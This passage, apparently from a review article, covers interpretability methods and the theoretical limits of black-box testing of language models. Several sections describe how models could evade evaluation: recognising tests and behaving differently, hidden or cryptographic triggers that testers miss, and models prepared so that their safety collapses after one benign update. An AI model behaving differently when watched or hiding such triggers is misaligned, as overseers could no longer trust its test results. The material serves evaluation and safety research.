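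One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

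A probe might also have found "Texas" in the activations, but the swap shows that the answer depended on it. The swap does not rule out other routes, and the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a remembered association alongside the two-step inference.

### How the model added 36 and 59

At school, children learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the ones. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9, which gives 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a different method.

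The model's features formed two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without carrying a 1 in either path.

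The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation for this prompt too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and separately learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its prediction error. An outsider would see a correct answer and a correct account of how people add, with nothing to suggest that the model had added differently.

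The last-digit feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, it was active just before the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Their account predicts this change, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and the result is stronger evidence for it than the graph alone.

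A much smaller model gives an idea of what a complete explanation would require. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add whole numbers and report that they verified it fully, including rare edge cases, with no known failures. Nobody has done anything comparable for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before Haiku can use these features, it has to detect that a reference list or a table of costs calls for addition and find the right numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work.

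### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement about prompts they chose, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the gaps come from the method. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, the graph can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small", the method couldn't trace a crucial step, from the features for opposites to those for "large", because that step seemed to work by changing which words the attention heads attended to.

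It is also hard to interpret cases where the method finds nothing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were sometimes active before it had begun the second line. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a chosen final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, so the features can influence what it writes. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graph doesn't show which.

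Some of the supporting interventions are also weaker evidence than others. The researchers held activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's final output, like the one from Austin to Sacramento.

The gaps are more serious for safety than for arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing alarming is only slightly reassuring. The work is also slow. A trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand one graph, plus time to check it, while a chatbot may receive millions of prompts a day.

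### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal representations of words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. They borrowed the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a space they can all read.

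Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the last layer, both at the current position and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts to remove whatever was peculiar to any one of them. For activations h at layer ℓ, with the averaged Jacobian Jℓ, the lens gives

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ h))

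where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into logits. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activations would tend to make the model say, now or later.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the count. Meanwhile, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

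Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these representations. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruption, although they hadn't directly trained it to do so. Removing the representations added by this training largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that these representations affect the model's behaviour.

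During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised it was being tested. When researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways the test would otherwise have missed.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although many important ones take several. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the next word instead. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. A model could therefore use information that the lens would never show.

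They also say the resemblance to the brain is partial. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals that loop back to the specialised processors, while a transformer passes information forward through the layers once for each token. They take no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discussed the paper with one of its authors over several rounds, and the Anthropic team revised it partly in response to their questions. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison but have a stake in the theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, reproduces a small example on an open model. The article concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

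### Can interpretability deliver?

A behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. For example, the logical operation "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs, so you can't tell from them which one the program uses. One might expect looking inside the program to settle the question.

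Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied neural networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits within a single network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a possible algorithm and using interventions to look for it inside the network, and found that more than one algorithm passed this test.

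Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation for the same behavior in networks that computed simple logical functions. Nobody knows how common this problem is in language models. Researchers can't list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so finding a convincing one doesn't rule out others. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it is less reassuring as a guide to how the model will act in a new situation, where two explanations that have led to the same predictions so far might lead to different ones.

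A more practical complaint is that simpler tools sometimes work better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes that used features from sparse autoencoders. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This was a fair test of sparse autoencoders as detectors, but detecting something already known is what probes do best. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hard part, and that a simple probe may then be enough to test it. They say their own method led them to mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, though they admit that this judgement is subjective and that they didn't record their expectations in advance.

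Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a large model has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to a series of interpretability methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. They would rather work from the top down, studying and controlling patterns across many neurons without first explaining each part.

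Some of the evidence from Anthropic supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple responses. But an engineer rarely needs to explain a whole model. Replacing Texas with California answered a specific question about one prompt without a theory of the model's other mechanisms. The Jacobian lens is arguably closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it looks for patterns across a whole layer rather than explaining each neuron.

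Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues responded to such difficulties in 2025 by proposing more modest aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes their approach as putting immediate safety uses first, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, without requiring a complete understanding of how the model works. A probe that reliably flags dangerous requests would count as a success even if nobody could explain the circuit behind it. Other researchers still want a complete causal account and are willing to devote substantial resources to it. The review doesn't take sides, partly because the field has not agreed on what counts as a successful result.

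With the pragmatic approach, designers may have no idea why a monitor fails in a new situation, because they never knew what made it work. But the approach's claims are easy to check, because the monitor either catches the dangerous requests or it doesn't. By contrast, the review criticizes researchers for often accepting explanations of mechanisms because they seem plausible.

Horvitz and West warned of "a narrowing window to understand AI" in an editorial of that title in Science on 4 June 2026. It is a one-page signed opinion piece, so the case for urgency has to rest on research published elsewhere.

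Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, but the review calls this assumption "largely untested". To test it, researchers would have to check whether people who can see inside a model do better at a specific task, such as catching a deceptive model, than people who can't.

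## What theory says about learning from inputs and outputs alone

Some limits on what people can learn about a machine without seeing inside it follow from reasoning alone. The oldest results predate language models by decades and concern mechanism, meaning how a machine produces its outputs. Recent results concern prediction, meaning how much a model's good behaviour in tests shows about its later behaviour.

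### Boxes that nobody may open

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs to a machine and record its outputs but can't open it. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine takes in a symbol, moves to a state that depends on the symbol and its previous state, and produces an output that depends on its state.

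Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp is on whenever the number of presses so far is even. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can do this. So can a machine with four states that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0, with the lamp on in states 0 and 2. The larger machine also tracks whether the count is a multiple of four, but this never affects the lamp, so an observer can't distinguish the two machines by pressing the button and watching the lamp, no matter how many times they press.

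Moore showed that for any machine that can get from each of its states to every other, there is a single smallest machine that behaves exactly like it, ignoring the names of the states. Experiments can at best identify that smallest machine. The machine being tested may be any of the larger ones that behave the same way.

He also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in some further one. For example, an experimenter who stops after a million presses can't rule out a third box that works like the other two for those presses and then leaves the lamp off for good.

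An experimenter who knows how many states a machine has can determine its behavior with a finite experiment, because the number of states limits how long the machine can count before its behavior changes. But the experiment may be impractically long. Moore illustrated this with machines that work like combination locks. A machine with about twenty states can check a twenty-digit combination, but there are 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 also needed a particular input to trigger the behavior, though that input was easy to guess.

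### A table that holds a conversation

Moore's boxes differ only in how they count. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but, he argues, doesn't think at all. He was challenging the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says.

Block notes that only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour of typing. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so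 on. The machine will respond sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Block's machine is close to an n-gram table whose contexts are entire conversations. An engineer could explain each reply by pointing to a line in the machine's list, but an interrogator couldn't tell from the replies alone that the list existed.

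One objection to Block is that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop taking his play as evidence of his intelligence, so the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances. Block also rejects the objection that any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce answers that nobody had put there. He doesn't think intelligence requires a brain like ours, either. He claims only that some ways of producing replies don't count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say much about what the ways that do count have in common.

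Even a reader who is unconvinced by these arguments about what counts as intelligent can accept that the machine and Aunt Bertha give the same kinds of replies by different means.

Block's machine is possible only in principle. If an interrogator types 100 words, and ten different words would make sense at each point, the programmers need to prepare for 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A chatbot that runs in a data centre and can discuss almost anything therefore isn't Block's machine. But reaching this conclusion requires knowing roughly how large the chatbot is, which no one could learn from its replies alone. The conclusion also rules out only one of a great many possible mechanisms.

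### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied small networks that had learned modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The networks learned to add on a clock with 59 hours, and the researchers found two different algorithms for the same task.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For 9 and 5, a clock hand pointing at 9 turns another five-twelfths of a circle and ends at 2. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network places both numbers on the edge of a circle and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock face. A midpoint in the direction of 1 also means 2, so opposite slices of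 the pizza share an answer.

The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c. For inputs a and b, and a whole number k that sets how the numbers are arranged around the face, the scores are roughly proportional to

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b) / 59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 59)

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. But the pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the face, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. With k = 1 and two numbers 29 hours apart, the factor is about 0.03. The networks compensate by using several values of k, each of which places different pairs of numbers opposite each other.

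A tester who sees only the answers can't tell which of the two algorithms a network uses, because both give correct answers. With access to the logits, the tester could check whether the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this check to help tell the algorithms apart. Here, grey-box access is enough to separate two mechanisms that output-only testing can't. But the researchers knew which two algorithms they were comparing, so they could work out where the scores would differ.

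### What a run of passed tests proves

Someone deciding whether to use a model may not care which algorithm it runs, as long as it keeps giving acceptable answers. For that purpose, the simplest result comes from elementary statistics. Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, one sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

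(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 3,000 trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%, meaning that a higher rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, starts from the rate instead and calculates that 2,996 trials give a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in a thousand inputs.

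The bound is useful, but it falls slowly as trials are added. Lowering it from one failure in a thousand to one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A service that answered 10 million prompts a day would fail 10,000 times daily at a rate of one in a thousand.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and makes 100 close paraphrases of each, the model may well respond the same way to every paraphrase of a question. In the extreme case, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

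The most restrictive condition is that p is the failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a model passes 3,000 questions in English, that puts no bound on its failures in Welsh, and increasing n with more English questions doesn't help. For the bound to account for Welsh, the test set must include Welsh in the proportion in which users write it.

### When the tests rarely reach the trigger

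Vishal Srivastava, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, calculated how large an error this last problem can cause. He considers models that behave differently on certain inputs, which he calls triggers, whether or not anyone planted them. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested mainly on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

His result concerns a tester who wants to estimate a model's average loss in real use, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad a response is. The tester doesn't know whether the model is safe, with no trigger, or unsafe, giving the same answers as the safe model except on trigger inputs. The probability of a trigger input is δ in real use and at most ε, which is much smaller, in the tests. The number of tests is m, and the loss gap L is the difference between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on all others.

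Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If each test contains the trigger with probability exactly ε, the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that all m tests miss it. When mε is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 5/6, so the expected error is at least (5/24)δL.

Suppose 24% of real inputs contain the trigger (δ = 0.24), but only one test input in 100,000 does. The loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so L = 1. The unsafe model gives a harmful answer only when the trigger is present, and always does so then. The safe model never gives one. Their true rates of harm are therefore 24% and zero. With 3,000 tests, mε is 0.03, well below 1/6, and the bound is 5/24 × 0.24 = 0.05. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error on one of the two models will be at least 5 percentage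 points.

There is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 tests contains the trigger, in which case the two models' records look the same and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of zero would be 24 points too low for the unsafe model. An estimate of 12% would be 12 points off for each model, and no single estimate can be closer than that to both. The expected error on the worse of the two is therefore at least 0.97 × 12, or about 11.6 points, which means Srivastava's constant is conservative by a factor of about two.

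The result applies to passive testing, where a program draws the test inputs at random from a fixed collection. With 3,000 tests, the condition on mε means that the trigger can occur in at most one test input in 18,000. The two models must also be indistinguishable on every input without the trigger. Srivastava allows for a model whose answers to triggers only partly distinguish it from the safe model, but his main theorem assumes that those answers are completely different.

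Most serious testers use earlier answers to choose the next question, and one who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava's separate bound for such adaptive testing is much weaker. When mε is at most 1/8, the expected error is at least 7εL/32, which depends on the small ε instead of the larger δ. With the numbers above, that lower bound is about two in a million. Srivastava explains that his proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs so that no strategy can find them faster than chance, but this also makes them, on average, just as rare in real use.

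To get a large error despite adaptive testing, he turns to cryptography. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger only if the second part solves a mathematical puzzle set by the first. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has a secret key that makes the puzzle easy, so every real input can be a trigger. A tester without the key can't construct a trigger in any feasible amount of time, and will do almost no better than chance at telling the safe model from the unsafe one. This assumes that certain puzzles are hard, which nobody has proved, and that the tester can't choose a solution and compute the puzzle that goes with it. The construction is a good model of deliberate sabotage, but a poor model of failures triggered by natural conditions such as snow.

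Srivastava also argues that access to the model's internals overcomes the barrier. He shows how many samples are enough to estimate the loss in real use if a probe can detect from the activations whether the model is in its unsafe mode. For a good probe (quality 0.9 on his scale, where 1 is perfect), the formula gives about 49,000 samples for an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. But some of these samples have to come from real use, and the output-only tester never had any of those. An output-only tester who had them and could score the answers would need no probe, because by the same inequality that Srivastava uses, averaging the scores of 738 real inputs would be enough. In this comparison, the advantage comes entirely from seeing what real users send.

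### Hypotheses that no finite test separates

Developers often want to know whether a model is "aligned", meaning roughly that it will act as they intend in all circumstances. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an alignment hypothesis as any complete account of how a model would behave in every possible interaction. A test supports one hypothesis uniquely only if no other hypothesis implies the same probabilities for the test's possible results.

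His theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that the possible hypotheses include some in which the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, and that two hypotheses agree on everything the tester can observe but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can determine which of the two is true. If two hypotheses give each observable interaction the same probability, they also give every possible record of the test the same probability, so a rule that uses only the record can't do better than guessing.

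The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't require the model to recognise tests, and Moore's box that changes after a million presses also satisfies the assumption. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is a reason to think the assumption might hold for actual models. Researchers have since measured how well models can do this (see "Experiments that compare output-only testing with inside access").

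Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Visible guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent that avoids lava and an agent that follows guardrails can both pass every test. The second agent may be fragile because it learned the wrong cue, or it may pursue a different goal whenever the guardrails are absent. The test results would be the same either way, though the remedies would probably differ.

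He is careful to say that this is a conditional result and not a universal impossibility. He also derives a more constructive bound. Let R be whether the model is in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if tests and real use look exactly alike and about 0.69 if the model can always tell them apart. The largest difference V between the probability of any response in tests and in real use then satisfies

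V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

If I(Z; R) is zero, the model's overall behaviour must be the same in both settings, because it has no information that distinguishes them. If it is 0.01, V can be as high as 0.14. A response could then appear, for example, in 43% of tests and 57% of real use, but one that never appears in tests could appear in at most about 3% of real use. Even a small leak of information allows a noticeable difference, although the bound doesn't imply that any particular model will behave differently.

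This agrees with the calculation about real inputs in the previous case. If testers replay a random sample of what users send, and the model can't distinguish the replays from the originals, both problems largely disappear. The zero-failure bound still applies, so 3,000 replays without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. Companies can draw the sample from their logs of real conversations, which outsiders usually don't have.

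### The same model after one update

The results so far assume that the model stays fixed. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026, ICML) ask what tests show about a model that its developer later trains a little further. They start with a list of forbidden question-answer pairs and call a model aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. A model is robustly aligned, for a given set of training examples, if it stays aligned after one training step of any size on those examples.

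They prove that the first property doesn't imply the second, for essentially any list of forbidden pairs and any training examples, including harmless ones. They also prove that no output-only test can certify the second property. Unlike the results about finite tests, this holds even with unlimited queries, because a tester could know a model's answer to every possible question and still not know how it would answer after an update.

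Models with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so its output is w₂ × w₁ × x. One model has weights 1 and 1, and another has 10 and 0.1, so both return x for every x. Each model then takes one training step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give 2, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first model's weights both become 1.1, so it now multiplies its input by 1.21. The second model's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so it multiplies its input by about 11. Because the models' outputs were identical before the update, only someone who could read the weights could have calculated this difference in advance.

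Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in language models they had deliberately prepared to behave this way. The update was a single training step on 32 harmless examples. The table gives some of their results for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the model's score on questions about information it was supposed to have forgotten, and zero means nothing leaked.

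| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | Correct answers to trivia (TriviaQA) | Leak of forgotten information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the update | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary, after general instructions | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0 |
| Prepared, before the update | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0 |
| Prepared, after general instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1 |
| Prepared, after school mathematics | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

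Before the update, the prepared Llama model scored a few points lower than the ordinary one, too small a gap to cause alarm. For Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, the prepared version scored higher on AdvBench than the ordinary one (94.8% against 85.2%). After the update, the prepared Llama model gave safe answers to fewer than one in ten of the harmful requests.

The effect depended on the update. Training on mathematics problems, which are quite unlike the general instructions used in the preparation, barely changed the prepared model. With a training step a tenth the size, the preparation didn't work at all. The resulting models either failed the tests before the update or changed little after it.

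The experiment is also weaker than the theorem because the prepared language models only did about as well as ordinary ones on particular tests, whereas the theorem's two models give identical answers to everything before the update. Bakman and colleagues accept that a sufficiently comprehensive test might have exposed the prepared models, but reply that whoever prepares a model can also train it to pass any fixed benchmark. They don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models, and whether it ever does is still an open question.

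### What a real model would have to be like

These are all worst-case results. They show that a certain kind of model could exist and that certain tests wouldn't detect it, but they don't show how common such models are. Srivastava says his bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

For the large errors to occur in practice, a model's behaviour has to depend on some circumstance that is common in use and rare in the tests. This condition is easily met, because users write in languages, dialects and moods that test sets cover badly, and a model can fail on them without anyone having intended it. The model must also show no sign of the fault on any other input, which is less plausible. A network uses the same weights for every prediction, so a fault that appears in one circumstance may well leave traces in similar ones, and a tester who notices a trace can follow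 it up. A fault that leaves no traces is more plausible if somebody built the trigger on purpose, or if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently during them. Finally, the tester must fail to think of the circumstance, which is likely if it is a secret code but much less likely if it is something familiar, such as snow.

The post-update result requires an unusual arrangement of weights, and researchers made all the examples known so far. Testers who see only outputs can rerun their tests after every update, and the prepared Llama model would have failed such a retest at once. Retesting works only if testers know the model has been updated and can test it before people rely on it.

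Under all of these theorems, a test can still prove a claim false. If a company says that its model never gives instructions for making a bomb, one transcript of the model doing so refutes the claim, regardless of the mechanism or how unusual the prompt was. Santos-Grueiro likewise counts finding concrete failures among the strengths of behavioural tests. Tests that find no such transcript can't prove the company's claim, but they can make some of the ways it could be false much less likely.

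Clean tests make a fault less likely, but how much less depends on how often the fault would show up. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has an ordinary fault that would show up in one test in a thousand. After 3,000 clean tests, that chance falls to about 0.05%. If the suspected fault is instead a trigger that occurs in one test in 100,000, the same 3,000 tests reduce the chance only from 1% to 0.97%. A tester who is confident after these tests that no such trigger exists must have been confident beforehand, on other grounds such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

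## Asking a model compared with measuring its probabilities

To test whether a language model has learned a rule of English grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is correct. The researcher can also measure the probability the model gives to each sentence, without asking it anything. With an open-weight model, the researcher can do both and see how well the replies substitute for the measurements. Most experiments of this kind concern grammar, because linguists have large collections of sentences with fairly clear right answers.

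### One pair of sentences, two methods

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. The verb should agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer to it, so a model that relied only on nearby words would tend to choose "is".

To compare the probabilities, a program runs each sentence through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The numbers in this table are invented.

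| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −18.0 | −18.0 |
| are / is | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| on the table | −4.0 | −4.1 |
| Total | −23.6 | −25.1 |

The total for "are" is 1.5 higher, so the model gives that sentence about 4.5 times the probability of the other (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). The opening words cancel out, so nearly all of the difference comes from the verb. In a real example from lecture slides by Futrell (2026), GPT-2 gave "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

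One might instead show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask for the number of the better English sentence. To answer correctly, the model has to know subject-verb agreement, interpret "better English sentence", keep track of which number belongs to which sentence, and base its answer on the comparison. A model could give "are" 4.5 times the probability of "is" and still reply "1" to every question of this form. Someone who saw only a wrong reply couldn't tell whether the model had failed at grammar or at answering the question.

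Raw probabilities can also mislead, because rare words make even a grammatical sentence improbable. In another of Futrell's examples, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, roughly 64 times lower. Researchers therefore compare sentences that match in everything except grammar.

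### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy (2023) gave the first systematic statement of the problem in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They used four tasks to test three Flan-T5 models, which had 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

| Task | Material | What the prompt asks |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023 | What word comes next? |
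| Word comparison | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which of these two words is more likely to come next? |
| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs | Is this a good sentence of English? (one sentence at a time) |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Which of these two sentences is better? |

For each task, Hu and Levy measured the relevant probabilities directly and also tried three kinds of prompt. Given "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", the direct method measures the probability the model gives to "wings". The simplest prompt puts a question before the same words, so the model still continues the sentence. Another gives an instruction, beginning "You are a helpful writing assistant". The most complex prompt quotes the fragment, asks for the best next word, and then adds "Answer:", which separates the fragment from the model's response.

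Word prediction gives the cleanest comparison because the direct method measures a model's next-word probabilities. A model that answered prompts perfectly would therefore give a word such as "wings" the same probability with or without a prompt, but none of the models did this consistently. Across the four tasks, direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted words best when it received an instruction. Prompted accuracy also rose when a model saw both sentences of a pair together, at least for the models that did better than chance.

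Hu and Levy then checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For most tasks, they correlated how strongly each method favoured the correct option over the incorrect one. For word prediction, they correlated the probabilities of the correct word. Agreement generally weakened as the prompt became less like a plain continuation of the text and the task became less like predicting a word. Asking a model a complex question that compares two whole sentences is far from direct measurement in both ways.

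Hu and Levy found an exception in a small test of text-davinci-003 in Mandarin. When they asked the model to compare sentences, it was right about 80% of the time, while its probabilities favoured the correct sentence only 60% of the time. They suggest that a model optimised for English may estimate the probability of an isolated Chinese sentence poorly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

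Even the prompted scores in these experiments came from probabilities. Hu and Levy measured how much probability the model gave to "1" and "2", or to "Yes" and "No", instead of collecting written replies. A tester who received only text would have had less information. The study left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models. Its prompts included no worked examples.

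Hu and Levy relate their results to the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use it on a particular occasion, when they may be tired or lose track of a long sentence. Hu and Levy propose that a language model's competence corresponds to the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance to the answers it gives when prompted.

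The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this kind of distinction. He argued that a model's failures are failures of competence, because the model computes its next-word distribution from its weights and the preceding text, and extra time doesn't change the result. He is right that models don't get tired, but as Hu and Levy point out, a few examples in the prompt, or room to write out some reasoning, can correct a model's errors without changing its weights. An example may teach the model something new, so a corrected error doesn't always show that the model already had the knowledge, but one failed prompt is still poor evidence that the model lacks it.

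### Do the results hold for newer models?

The gap that Hu and Levy found depends on the size of the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found that asking models about grammar gave slightly better results than comparing probabilities when the models were large enough. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found a much larger advantage for asking in some models.

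The linguist Robert Pasternak tested whether models put emphasis in the right place. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, such as capitals and italics, and tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance, and for the smaller models, comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking the model to choose. But the best result came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters. It chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 91.7% with another, well above the score from its probabilities.

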